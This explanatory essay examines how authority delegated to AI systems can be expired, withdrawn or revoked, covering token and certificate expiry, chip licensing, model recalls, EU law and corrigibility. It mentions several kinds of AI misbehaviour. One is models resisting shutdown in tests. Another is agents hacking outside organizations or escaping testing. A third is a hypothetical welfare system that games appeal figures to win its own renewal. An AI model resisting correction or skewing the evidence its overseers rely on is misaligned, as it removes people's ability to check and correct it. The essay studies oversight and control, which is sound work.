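2. This gives people influence beyond their votes, because they can strike, emigrate or refuse to carry out orders.
3. As AI gets better and cheaper at this work, companies and countries that keep using people fall behind those that don't. People then become less necessary and lose influence.
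4. The losses reinforce each other. Companies that run on AI can use their profits to lobby for favorable laws, and a government that lives on taxes from those companies has less reason to listen to anyone else.

Elections and shareholder votes might continue throughout, but there would never be a single grant of power for anyone to refuse or revoke. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be permanent.

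Critics reply that people can ask AI systems to watch for growing dependence and help prevent it, if those systems do what their users want. A gradual change also leaves time to respond. But noticing the problem doesn't solve it if each country fears that holding back will only help its rivals. Countries would have to agree to hold back together, and AI advisers might or might not make that easier.

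Another reply is that people can keep power without working, as pensioners do because they vote and own property. But pensioners live in societies that still need other people's work, and their rights depend on courts and police that need people to run them. Machines replaced most farm workers without making voters powerless, but those workers found other jobs that needed doing, and the argument is about AI that could do those jobs too.

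Oil-rich states are a partial test of this argument, since a government with oil money depends less on its citizens' taxes. Many such governments are autocratic, which fits the argument. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive when a government needs its people's money less, although Norway still needs its people to run the country. The argument gives good reason to doubt that formal rights are enough, but it is much less convincing as a forecast, because nobody has yet measured how much of people's influence comes from being needed.

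### Keeping a way back

Staff can keep their skills by practicing them, but it matters which skills they practice. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away parts of the automation. The pilots could still fly by hand quite well, though they rarely did it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the plane's position without a map display. So if an organization wants to be able to work without its AI, its staff probably have to practice the judgment involved as well as the routine steps. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now" in medicine.

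It also helps to decide early whether to take power back. Zhou's hospital tried colonoscopy software for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients when they used the software and 41.8 percent when they didn't, so the unit stopped using it. Stopping was easy because the doctors could still do the work without it and nobody had reorganized the clinic around it.

A second supplier costs more but can make it possible to stop relying on the first. In 2014 NASA hired both Boeing and SpaceX to fly astronauts to the International Space Station, under contracts worth up to $4.2 billion and $2.6 billion. Ten years later Boeing's capsule had thruster trouble as it approached the station with two astronauts aboard. NASA sent the capsule back empty and brought the astronauts home on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. With Boeing alone, NASA would have had to choose between trusting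 the faulty capsule and finding another country to help. SpaceX could help because it was already flying, whereas a company that had only won a contract would have been no help for years.

A fallback also needs a realistic test. In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved about five million customers off the systems of its former owner, Lloyds, and up to 1.9 million of them lost access to online banking. An investigation by the law firm Slaughter and May found that TSB had tested only one of the two data centers it planned to use. Since January 2025, EU law has required banks and other financial firms to make and test plans for leaving the technology suppliers that support their critical work. It is too early to know how well those plans work in a real exit.

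A rehearsal also shows how much notice a principal needs. If the city in the payroll example finds that replacing the company would take a year, it can require the company to keep working for a year after notice. That term will be easiest to get before the city signs the contract, while it still has its own clerks.

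## Making an AI system's access expire or withdrawing it

In practice, an AI agent has whatever authority its passwords, permissions and computers give it. Suppose a company uses an agent to book employee travel. The agent has a digital key to the company's email, permission to spend $2,000 a trip, rented computers to run on, and a model that an AI developer hosts. The company can announce that the agent no longer acts for it, but the agent can keep buying tickets until someone cuts off its access.

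| What the agent has | How to end it | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials, such as a key to an email account | Cancel them or let them expire | Services that haven't heard of the cancellation still accept them |
| Permissions, such as a spending limit | Change the settings at each service | Permissions that nobody remembers granting |
| Computing power | Shut down the machines | Copies of the agent on other machines |
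| The model | The developer stops running it | Copies that other people have downloaded |

None of these steps cancels tickets the agent has already bought or deletes emails it has copied elsewhere.

### A token that expires and one that doesn't

Online services usually give software access through a token, a short piece of data that works like a temporary key. Suppose an employee, Maria, wants the travel agent to read her calendar for an hour:

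1. Maria logs in to the calendar service and approves read-only access.
2. The service gives the agent a signed token that lists what the agent may do and expires at 3:00.
3. The agent sends the token with every request. The service checks the signature and compares the expiry time with its own clock.
4. After 3:00 the service refuses the token, even if Maria has forgotten about it.

Suppose the token has no expiry date, and Maria learns at 2:10 that someone has hijacked the agent. She has to find the right setting and cancel the token. The service that issued it then adds it to a list of canceled tokens, which every service that accepts such tokens has to check. If one of them relies on a copy from that morning, the hijacker can still get in. The company is in much the same position as the parents whose corner shop hasn't heard that they dismissed the babysitter.

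Cancellation is faster when everything works, because it can take effect within seconds. The one-hour token would have left the hijacker 50 minutes, enough for an agent that makes one payment a second to make 3,000 payments.

Many systems combine expiry and withdrawal. The agent gets a one-hour token and a separate credential for requesting new ones. Canceling that credential stops the next renewal, so a service that misses the cancellation notice will accept the old token for an hour at most. But if renewal is automatic, the agent's authority outlasts each token and continues until someone objects, as it does under the EU's tacit renewal of delegated powers.

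### Website certificates

The best evidence on expiry and cancellation comes from website security. A secure site sends the browser a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a particular cryptographic key belongs to that site. Anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires or browsers receive notice that the authority has canceled it.

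Browsers often didn't learn that a certificate had been canceled. At first, certificate authorities published lists of canceled certificates, and a browser had to download a whole list to check one site. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month test in which only 86.1 percent of the addresses for these lists were available. A later method let the browser ask about a single certificate, but waiting for the answer slowed browsing. Websites could also fetch a recent proof of validity and send it to the browser themselves, but only 3 percent of certificates were on servers that supported this.

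*TLS hardening* (2014) adds that many browsers never checked for cancellations, and that some connected anyway when a check failed. Browser makers allowed this because a strict browser would lock people out of working websites whenever an authority's server was down. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites research that found the servers too unreliable for mandatory checks. In normal times, authorities had canceled only about 1.3 percent of certificates, so strict checking would mostly have inconvenienced people visiting safe sites. But a thief who controls someone's connection can block the check, and a lenient browser will then accept the canceled certificate.

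A certificate can expire without the browser receiving a message, because the browser reads the expiry date in the certificate and compares it with its own clock. The thief can't change the date without invalidating the authority's signature, and blocking the connection to the authority doesn't help him. To get a new certificate, he would have to prove that he controls the site's address.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of certificates in stages. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that relying on cancellation alone is "untenable," while browsers enforce expiry dates very reliably. Twenty-five authorities voted in favor, as did Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, and five authorities abstained. The dates in the table come from DigiCert, a certificate authority.

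| Date of issue | Maximum lifetime | Time left if a thief steals the key on day 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before March 15, 2026 | 398 days | 388 days |
| From March 15, 2026 | 200 days | 190 days |
| From March 15, 2027 | 100 days | 90 days |
| From March 15, 2029 | 47 days | 37 days |

Thirty-seven days is a long time for a thief to have a bank's key, so authorities still cancel certificates. Browser makers have found better ways to distribute these cancellations. Firefox, for example, now downloads a compressed list of them in advance. Shorter certificate lifetimes limit the damage when a cancellation doesn't reach the browser.

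Short certificate lifetimes also make accidental expiry more likely. With a 47-day limit, a website needs about eight certificates a year, which is hard to manage without automatic renewal. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's network software left millions of customers of the British phone company O2 without mobile data for most of a day.

The browser makers could insist on shorter lifetimes because a certificate is useless if browsers reject it. When certificate authorities refused to accept a 398-day limit in 2020, Apple imposed it anyway, according to Ristić (2025). Banks and email providers could similarly refuse long-lived tokens from AI agents, even if the agents' owners would find such tokens more convenient.

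### Authenticated delegation to AI agents

A service that receives an ordinary token may not be able to tell whether it is dealing with a person or an AI agent, or whose agent it is. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding this information to OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind many "log in with" buttons. One token would identify the user and another the agent. The user would sign a third, a "delegation token", that links the two, sets out what the agent may do, and includes an expiry time or an address where services can check whether it has been cancelled.

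South and colleagues want the limits written so that ordinary software can enforce them. An agent told to stay away from "sensitive data" may misunderstand the instruction or be tricked by a malicious web page into ignoring it. But if the token opens only one project's folder, the agent can't read the payroll files even if it is fooled.

Such limits are harder to write for tasks than for files. A task such as "draft a financial report" could involve thousands of different actions. South and colleagues suggest that an AI system could translate plain instructions into formal permissions for the user to review. They admit they haven't worked out how to test the translation. They also warn that people who get too many requests for approval stop reading them, so a user may approve a mistake.

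The proposal helps only with services that check these tokens. If Maria gives the agent her password instead, the agent's login looks like her own, and she has to change the password to end its access. An agent with broad permissions may also be able to create new credentials, which can outlast the original token unless the service links them to it.

Time limits aren't enough for an agent that spends money, since it can spend a lot in an hour. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that checks the agent's current authority before each transaction, reserves the amount against a total limit, and only then issues a single-use credential. If a company reduces the limit at noon, the new limit applies to the next purchase. But every purchase needs a fresh check, so if the records are unavailable, the system must either refuse legitimate purchases or accept the same risk as the lenient browsers.

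### Chips that need a new license

A government might want to stop a developer from training or running an AI model even if the developer refuses to cooperate. Under "offline licensing," an AI chip would stop working unless its owner regularly obtained a new license from a regulator. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, gives a detailed design:

1. The regulator signs a license for one chip, with a serial number and an allowance of clock cycles, the basic steps in which a chip works.
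2. The chip checks the signature, confirms that the license is new, and records it as used.
3. The chip subtracts each cycle from the allowance as it runs.
4. When the allowance reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another license.

Petrie's sample license allows a quadrillion cycles, which would last about a week on a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second. The regulator could disable a smuggled chip or pause a dangerous project by not issuing another license, without needing a connection to the chip.

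In 2024, Petrie thought a firmware update, which changes a chip's built-in software, could let some existing chips support this within a year. Nvidia's H100 seemed to have the necessary security features. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) expected that manufacturers would have to build the feature into future chips, and that regulations or a treaty would probably have to require it.

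The design has several weaknesses, most of which Petrie acknowledges. Someone with physical access to a chip might tamper with the meter, although doing this to thousands would be difficult. A flaw in one version of the firmware could let owners avoid the limit indefinitely by never updating. Anyone who stole the regulator's signing key could issue unlimited licenses, so Petrie suggests requiring signatures from several regulators.

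Owners could also stockpile licenses. Ten one-week licenses would keep a chip running for ten weeks after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests making owners prove that they have used their old licenses before they get more.

The memory that records used licenses may also limit how short each license can be. Petrie's more secure option uses memory that can't be rewritten, which might have room for only tens or hundreds of entries. If a chip is to last five years and can record 100 licenses, each license has to last about 18 days. If it can record only ten, each has to last six months, which is much too long for an emergency.

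Licensing also cannot target a particular program. The chip counts cycles whether it is running a dangerous AI agent or a hospital's scheduling software, so stopping one could mean stopping both. Whoever controls the licenses would gain enormous power over everyone who depends on the chips, and that power would need effective limits.

### Withdrawing a hosted model

Developers can withdraw a model quickly if it runs only on computers they control or rent. On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The government was apparently worried about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

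Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including Americans. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that the company also had to ask Amazon's cloud business to end access there. The government lifted the order on June 30, after Anthropic added a new filter, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

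The episode shows that a government can have a hosted model withdrawn within hours. The withdrawal was probably also easier because the models were only three days old, so customers had had little time to come to depend on them, and because Anthropic's older models stayed available. Anthropic complied but objected that a narrow flaw didn't justify "recalling a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people."

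### What EU law allows

The EU's AI Act deals separately with stopping an AI system and withdrawing the model behind it. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Where appropriate, the overseer must be able to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

These rules aren't yet in force. Lawmakers postponed most high-risk requirements to December 2, 2027, and those for systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The rules also won't cover every AI agent. An agent that screens job applicants will usually count as high-risk, but one that books flights usually won't.

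*Article 93* of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission "request" that a developer restrict the availability of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks), withdraw it or recall it. For AI systems, the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system from reaching new users, and recall as getting it back from those who already have it or disabling it for them.

A developer that refuses such a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that could exceed €9 billion, according to Christoph (2026) in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission may first open a formal dialogue, in which the developer can offer safety measures that the Commission then makes binding.

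The Commission has had these enforcement powers since August 2, 2026. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that its AI Office sent those first formal requests on August 24. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said publicly that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By early December the Commission didn't appear to have had any model withdrawn or recalled.

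It may be some time before it does. The AI Office prefers informal talks with developers, and Christoph warns that it has too few staff to oversee the most advanced models. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, and that it was unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. A power to take models off the market is of little use against a model that was never on it, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions.

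### Downloaded weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, stored in ordinary computer files. A model with 70 billion weights takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run the model without contacting its developer. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can't shut off their copies and usually can't tell who has them.

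In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to approved researchers. About a week later someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. Meta asked websites to remove copies, but it couldn't delete the ones people had already saved.

An expiry date wouldn't reliably stop people from using a model they have already downloaded. The program that runs the weights would have to enforce the date, and a user can edit or replace that program. The developer can end a user's legal right to the model, but the files will still work. The European Commission could have a developer stop offering downloads in the EU, but that wouldn't remove existing copies there or elsewhere. Chip licensing could make large models harder to run, but only if most suitable chips required licenses, and smaller models can run on ordinary computers.

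A released model keeps any dangerous abilities it had. But it matters less as newer models overtake it, and defenders may have time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

Some users want downloadable models because no one can take them away. A business that ran its own copy of a model in June 2026 didn't have to worry that a government order to the developer would shut the model down overnight. However, a developer that releases a model's weights can no longer withdraw it from anyone, including people who would misuse it. The developer can first host the model for several months and release the weights only if no serious problems emerge.

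## Whether these tools would work on AI systems

Suppose a legislature authorizes an AI system to approve and refuse welfare claims for a whole country. The system checks each application against the eligibility rules and the applicant's tax records, then starts the payments or sends a refusal. It decides one claim a second, day and night. If a caseworker decides 20 claims a day, it would take 4,320 caseworkers working every day to match the system.

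The legislature could use the same tools on this AI system as on a minister or an agency. But each tool relies on an assumption that has been roughly true of human delegates and may not be true of AI.

| Tool | Use on the welfare system | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The authority ends after a set term unless the legislature renews it | The delegate has little influence on the renewal debate |
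| Objection | The legislature can cancel a decision within 60 days | Decisions come slowly enough to review |
| Repeal | The legislature passes a law ending the authority | The legislature can tell how well the delegate is doing |
| Removal | The agency replaces the system with another | The delegate stops when dismissed, and its successor is different |

### Expiry and the renewal debate

An expiry date still puts the burden on whoever wants the power to continue. But legislators need evidence to decide on renewal, and most of it would come from the AI system's own records. The agency's staff might use the same AI model to write their report, and legislators might use it to summarize that report.

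Human delegates also influence debates over renewing their authority, as the intelligence agencies did over Section 702. An AI system could do so without anyone intending it. If its developer trained it to keep the number of successful appeals low, it might learn to word refusals so that fewer people appeal. The low number would then make the system look good when legislators voted on renewal.

The legislature can avoid this problem by collecting its own evidence. Caseworkers could decide a random sample of claims without seeing the system's answers, and auditors could compare their decisions with the system's. The agency must also be able to keep working if the authority lapses. If it has dismissed its caseworkers, legislators will probably renew the authority whatever the auditors find.

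### Five million decisions in 60 days

An AI welfare system that made one decision a second would make 5,184,000 decisions during a 60-day objection period. If 1 percent were wrong, there would be 51,840 mistakes. The European Parliament received 901 delegated acts in five years, and the system would make that many decisions in about 15 minutes.

The legislature could delay every decision by 60 days, but people who need money for rent can't wait that long. If decisions take effect at once, the agency can later pay someone the money it wrongly refused them, but they may already have lost their home.

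Even when a system makes decisions too fast for reviewers to read them all, the legislature can learn how it performs overall from a random sample. If reviewers check 2,000 decisions and the true error rate is 1 percent, they will find about 20 mistakes, enough to estimate the rate at between 0.6 and 1.4 percent.

A sample is much worse at finding mistakes that affect a small group. Suppose one claimant in 10,000 has a rare disability and the system wrongly refuses everyone who has it. It would wrongly refuse about 518 people in 60 days, but a sample of 2,000 has an 82 percent chance of including none of them. Appeals would probably reveal the problem sooner, if they know how to appeal.

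A power to object works better on the system's rules than on its individual decisions. Each new version could wait 60 days before it handles real claims, much as a delegated act waits before it becomes law. A committee can't read an AI model the way it reads a regulation, but the agency could run the new version on last year's claims and show the committee where its answers differ from the old version's.

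### Can the legislature judge the delegate?

A repeal needs a majority who think something has gone wrong. Mistakes in deciding welfare claims are fairly easy to spot, because the law defines who is eligible and a trained person can check the answer. They are harder to spot if the delegate is better at the job than anyone who might check its work.

Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government have always tacitly assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly comparable minds. He imagines a superintelligent system with a limited role in government, such as checking whether countries comply with treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve it, and its authority must be renewed regularly. He also assumes that the system tries to do its job.

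Rost applies six tests from political theory and AI safety research, and the arrangement fails at least four. The system's role would tend to grow, and too much would depend on that single system. Better institutions might solve those two problems. But citizens also couldn't follow the system's reasons or effectively contest its decisions, and Rost thinks addressing those failures requires new political theory.

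His most useful point is that the usual checks would fail together. A central bank may explain its decisions badly, but legislators can still question its governors, compare inflation with the target and appoint someone else. When a delegate is far more capable than its overseers, every check depends on their ability to evaluate it, so losing that ability weakens all of them. An override and a renewal vote are then of little use, because nobody knows when to override the delegate or whether to renew its authority.

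One objection is that Rost's tests come from democratic theory, so a superintelligent ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that rigged tests would not give mixed results for existing institutions, as his do. This only partly answers the objection, because tests that distinguish between central banks and sentencing software could still be impossible for any superintelligence to pass.

A better objection is that people can often judge results without following the reasoning behind them. Rost partly accepts this. He suggests limiting such systems to subjects where people can assess the outcome, and having several systems check one another. Welfare claims mostly meet the first condition. He also distinguishes reasoning that someone keeps hidden from reasoning that no human could follow. In 2016 Wisconsin's highest court let judges consult a commercial program that predicts reoffending, although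 its maker kept the method secret. People could have understood the program if they had seen it. A government buying an AI system for welfare claims can insist on seeing its records and test results before signing the contract.

Rost's argument about growth applies even to a modest system. If the welfare system does well, legislators may add housing benefits, then disability assessments, then decisions about taking children into care. They would approve each step democratically, but the last is much harder to check than the first, and repealing the whole arrangement would by then be far more disruptive.

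### Dismissal and the successor

Dismissing today's software mostly requires canceling its credentials and shutting down the machines it runs on. A more capable system might be able to prevent this. In tests, AI models have sometimes resisted being stopped, and in October 2026 Anthropic reported unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

Rost compares such a system to the Roman dictators, whom the Senate appointed in emergencies for at most six months. Cincinnatus took the job in 458 BC, dealt with the crisis and resigned after sixteen days. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator wasn't much more capable than other Romans and had to live among them afterward. Neither would be true of a superintelligent system.

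Removing a system also helps less if its replacement makes many of the same mistakes, as a newer version from the same developer may. Suppose the old and new systems each get 3 percent of claims wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong on about 900 claims in a million. If the new system repeats half of the old one's mistakes, both will be wrong on about 15,000. A rival developer's system is more likely to make different mistakes, though developers often train their models on similar data.

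Rost says that replacing personnel "has no analogue" when the delegate isn't a person. This seems too strong for an AI system that handles welfare claims. The agency can test a replacement on a million old claims before using it, which nobody can do with a new official. It can also go back to the previous version if the new one is worse, as long as the developer still offers it.

### What Anthropic asks of Claude

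Some developers try to train their models to accept dismissal. In January 2026 Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution*, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith. It describes the character and behavior Anthropic wants from its general-access Claude models, and Anthropic also uses it in training. *Claude's Constitution* asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to "adjust, correct, retrain, or shut down" AI systems, and generally to put this before its other ethical values during the current period of AI development.

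Claude may still disagree and, like a conscientious objector, may refuse to take part in something it finds abhorrent. If the welfare agency told Claude to cut off eligible people because of their politics, Claude could refuse. But if the agency told it to stop processing claims, it shouldn't lie, sabotage the change or secretly keep paying people.

The main reason is that developers can't yet verify whether a model has good values. Askell and Carlsmith compare four cases:

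| | Model accepts correction | Model resists correction |
|---|---|---|
| Good values | People lose a little | Things may go well, but only by luck |
| Bad values | People can prevent the disaster | The result could be catastrophic |

Suppose, for illustration, that a model with good values does 1 unit of harm by accepting correction when it is right, and a model with bad values does 100 units by resisting. If there is a 10 percent chance that the values are bad, accepting correction has an expected harm of 0.9 units and resisting has an expected harm of 10. Resisting becomes the better policy only when the chance of bad values falls below about 1 percent. This fits Anthropic's plan to give Claude more autonomy as methods for establishing trust improve.

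The calculation assumes that the people doing the correcting will use their power well. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that a model that always obeyed would be only as good as whoever controlled it, which is one reason they let Claude refuse. They also admit that they may be constraining a trustworthy model in ways they would regret if they could verify its values. "We feel the pain of this tension," they write, and they accept that the whole approach could be wrong. They still want Claude to accept correction even if it doesn't find their reasons convincing.

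This helps the legislature less than it might seem, because the welfare agency would be a customer of Anthropic. When those who instruct Claude disagree about safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say, although Anthropic must itself obey the law. Klaassen and Schroeder (2026) warn in Lawfare that the language of constitutions can obscure who has power over the model.

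The document also doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialized models. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, argues that it doesn't govern the version of Claude that Anthropic supplied to the military. A legislature would have to find out whether the document covers a model built for welfare claims. Even if it does, the agency would need its own way to shut the system off, because Anthropic warns that Claude's behavior may not always match the document.

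### When events outrun the institutions

The welfare system is fast, but the rules it applies change slowly. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers a wider speedup, arguing that AI that can replace human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. Governments would then have to make many hard-to-reverse decisions in quick succession. At that pace, a five-year sunset clause would come up for renewal after fifty years' worth of change.

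To illustrate the danger, they imagine the last century happening ten times faster, so that the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a 24-hour deadline would probably have led the negotiators to choose a much riskier course.

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that AI could help governments decide faster, and they want governments to start building tools for this now. But they expect human brains and fixed institutional schedules to remain a bottleneck. They also argue that governments can't leave every problem to future AI, because some problems will arrive before there is an AI they can trust, and some agreements to share power are possible only in advance.

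How much the speed of an AI system matters depends on whether the principal controls the pace of decisions. A legislature can slow its own welfare system to one decision every ten seconds to allow time for review, but it can't slow a rival country's weapons program, and it will be tempted to give an AI system broad authority to respond. These tools are therefore weakest for the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

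### The case for handing decisions to AI

Some people conclude from the same facts that humans should eventually stop making most of the important decisions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that AI systems could be wiser, kinder and faster than any human government. The blogger points out that past societies accepted slavery and torture, and thinks ours is probably making terrible mistakes too. If the future contains vast numbers of conscious digital minds, a human government that ignored their interests could cause enormous suffering.

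The essay sets six conditions for handing over most decisions:

1. There is strong evidence that the AI systems aren't secretly pursuing other goals.
2. They are very good at moral philosophy, perhaps in the judgment of professional philosophers.
3. They are willing to revise their values and don't try to make their current ones permanent.
4. Their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
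5. They are far more intelligent than people.
6. They have done well at less important work, such as running a company, and have then spent a period advising people on major decisions.

These conditions rule out handing most decisions to AI systems today because, according to the essay, current models lack stable preferences. Bentham's Bulldog also wants humans to be able to reverse an early handover through a legal process, something like a constitutional convention.

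Bentham's Bulldog argues against humans keeping a veto over an AI's decisions, because giving a beginner a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. That's a good argument if everyone knows who the better player is, as they do in chess because someone wins. But no comparable result shows who is better at deciding how a society should live, and a veto is most valuable when the AI has a flaw that the tests missed. The sixth condition can't fully rule out such a flaw, because an AI that behaves well while people can dismiss it might behave differently once they can't.

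The reversibility requirement is also hard to reconcile with one of the essay's favored routes to a handover, giving digital minds political rights. Suppose a country has 50 million human voters and 500 million AI voters. If every human voted to take back control, they would have about 9 percent of the vote, so the legal process would have to exclude the AI voters or depend on their consent. Bentham's Bulldog could reply that denying a vote to conscious beings would be a serious injustice, which is hard to dismiss if the AIs are conscious. But that possible injustice is a reason to settle the terms for taking power back before creating so many AI voters.

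Others oppose handing authority to AI at all. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that efficiency and security are never worth the loss of legitimacy or self-determination, after Axios reported that some people at the company thought advanced AI might eventually take over some decisions. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that he wants AI to remain subject to democratic processes. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democracy is valuable mainly because of the decisions it produces. If so, a good enough AI could replace it. But if the AI turned out not to be good enough, people who had lost the power to correct their government would also have lost their best protection.

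### A grant the legislature could take back

The safest design for welfare claims would probably give the AI system only decisions that people can easily check and reverse. It would approve clear claims itself and send the rest to caseworkers, and only caseworkers could refuse a claim. Its authority would expire every year, and each new version would take effect only after 60 days. The agency would control the payment system and issue the AI system credentials that expire daily. A system from a second developer would handle a tenth of the claims, so a tested replacement would already be running.

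If a fifth of the claims went to caseworkers, they would receive 17,280 a day. The agency would mix in 2,000 unmarked claims that the system had approved, so that caseworkers couldn't assume every claim deserved a refusal. Their reviews would also provide the independent evidence for the renewal vote. If they disagreed with more than 40 of the 2,000 approvals, the system would stop approving claims until the agency found out why. A serious fault would then affect perhaps a day or two of decisions instead of 60 days' worth.

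The agency would need 964 caseworkers on duty each day, compared with 4,320 if people decided every claim. Some claimants would wait longer. If caseworkers get 3 percent of the difficult claims wrong and the system would get only 1 percent wrong, having people decide those claims adds about 346 mistakes a day.

Even then, the legislature could not easily stop using AI. The 964 caseworkers can decide 19,280 claims a day, so without either system the backlog would grow by more than 67,000 claims daily. The agency could make provisional payments to everyone waiting and correct them later, but it would pay many ineligible people and might never recover the money. To stop without a backlog, it would have to keep thousands more caseworkers employed and practiced, which would eliminate most of the savings that made the system attractive.
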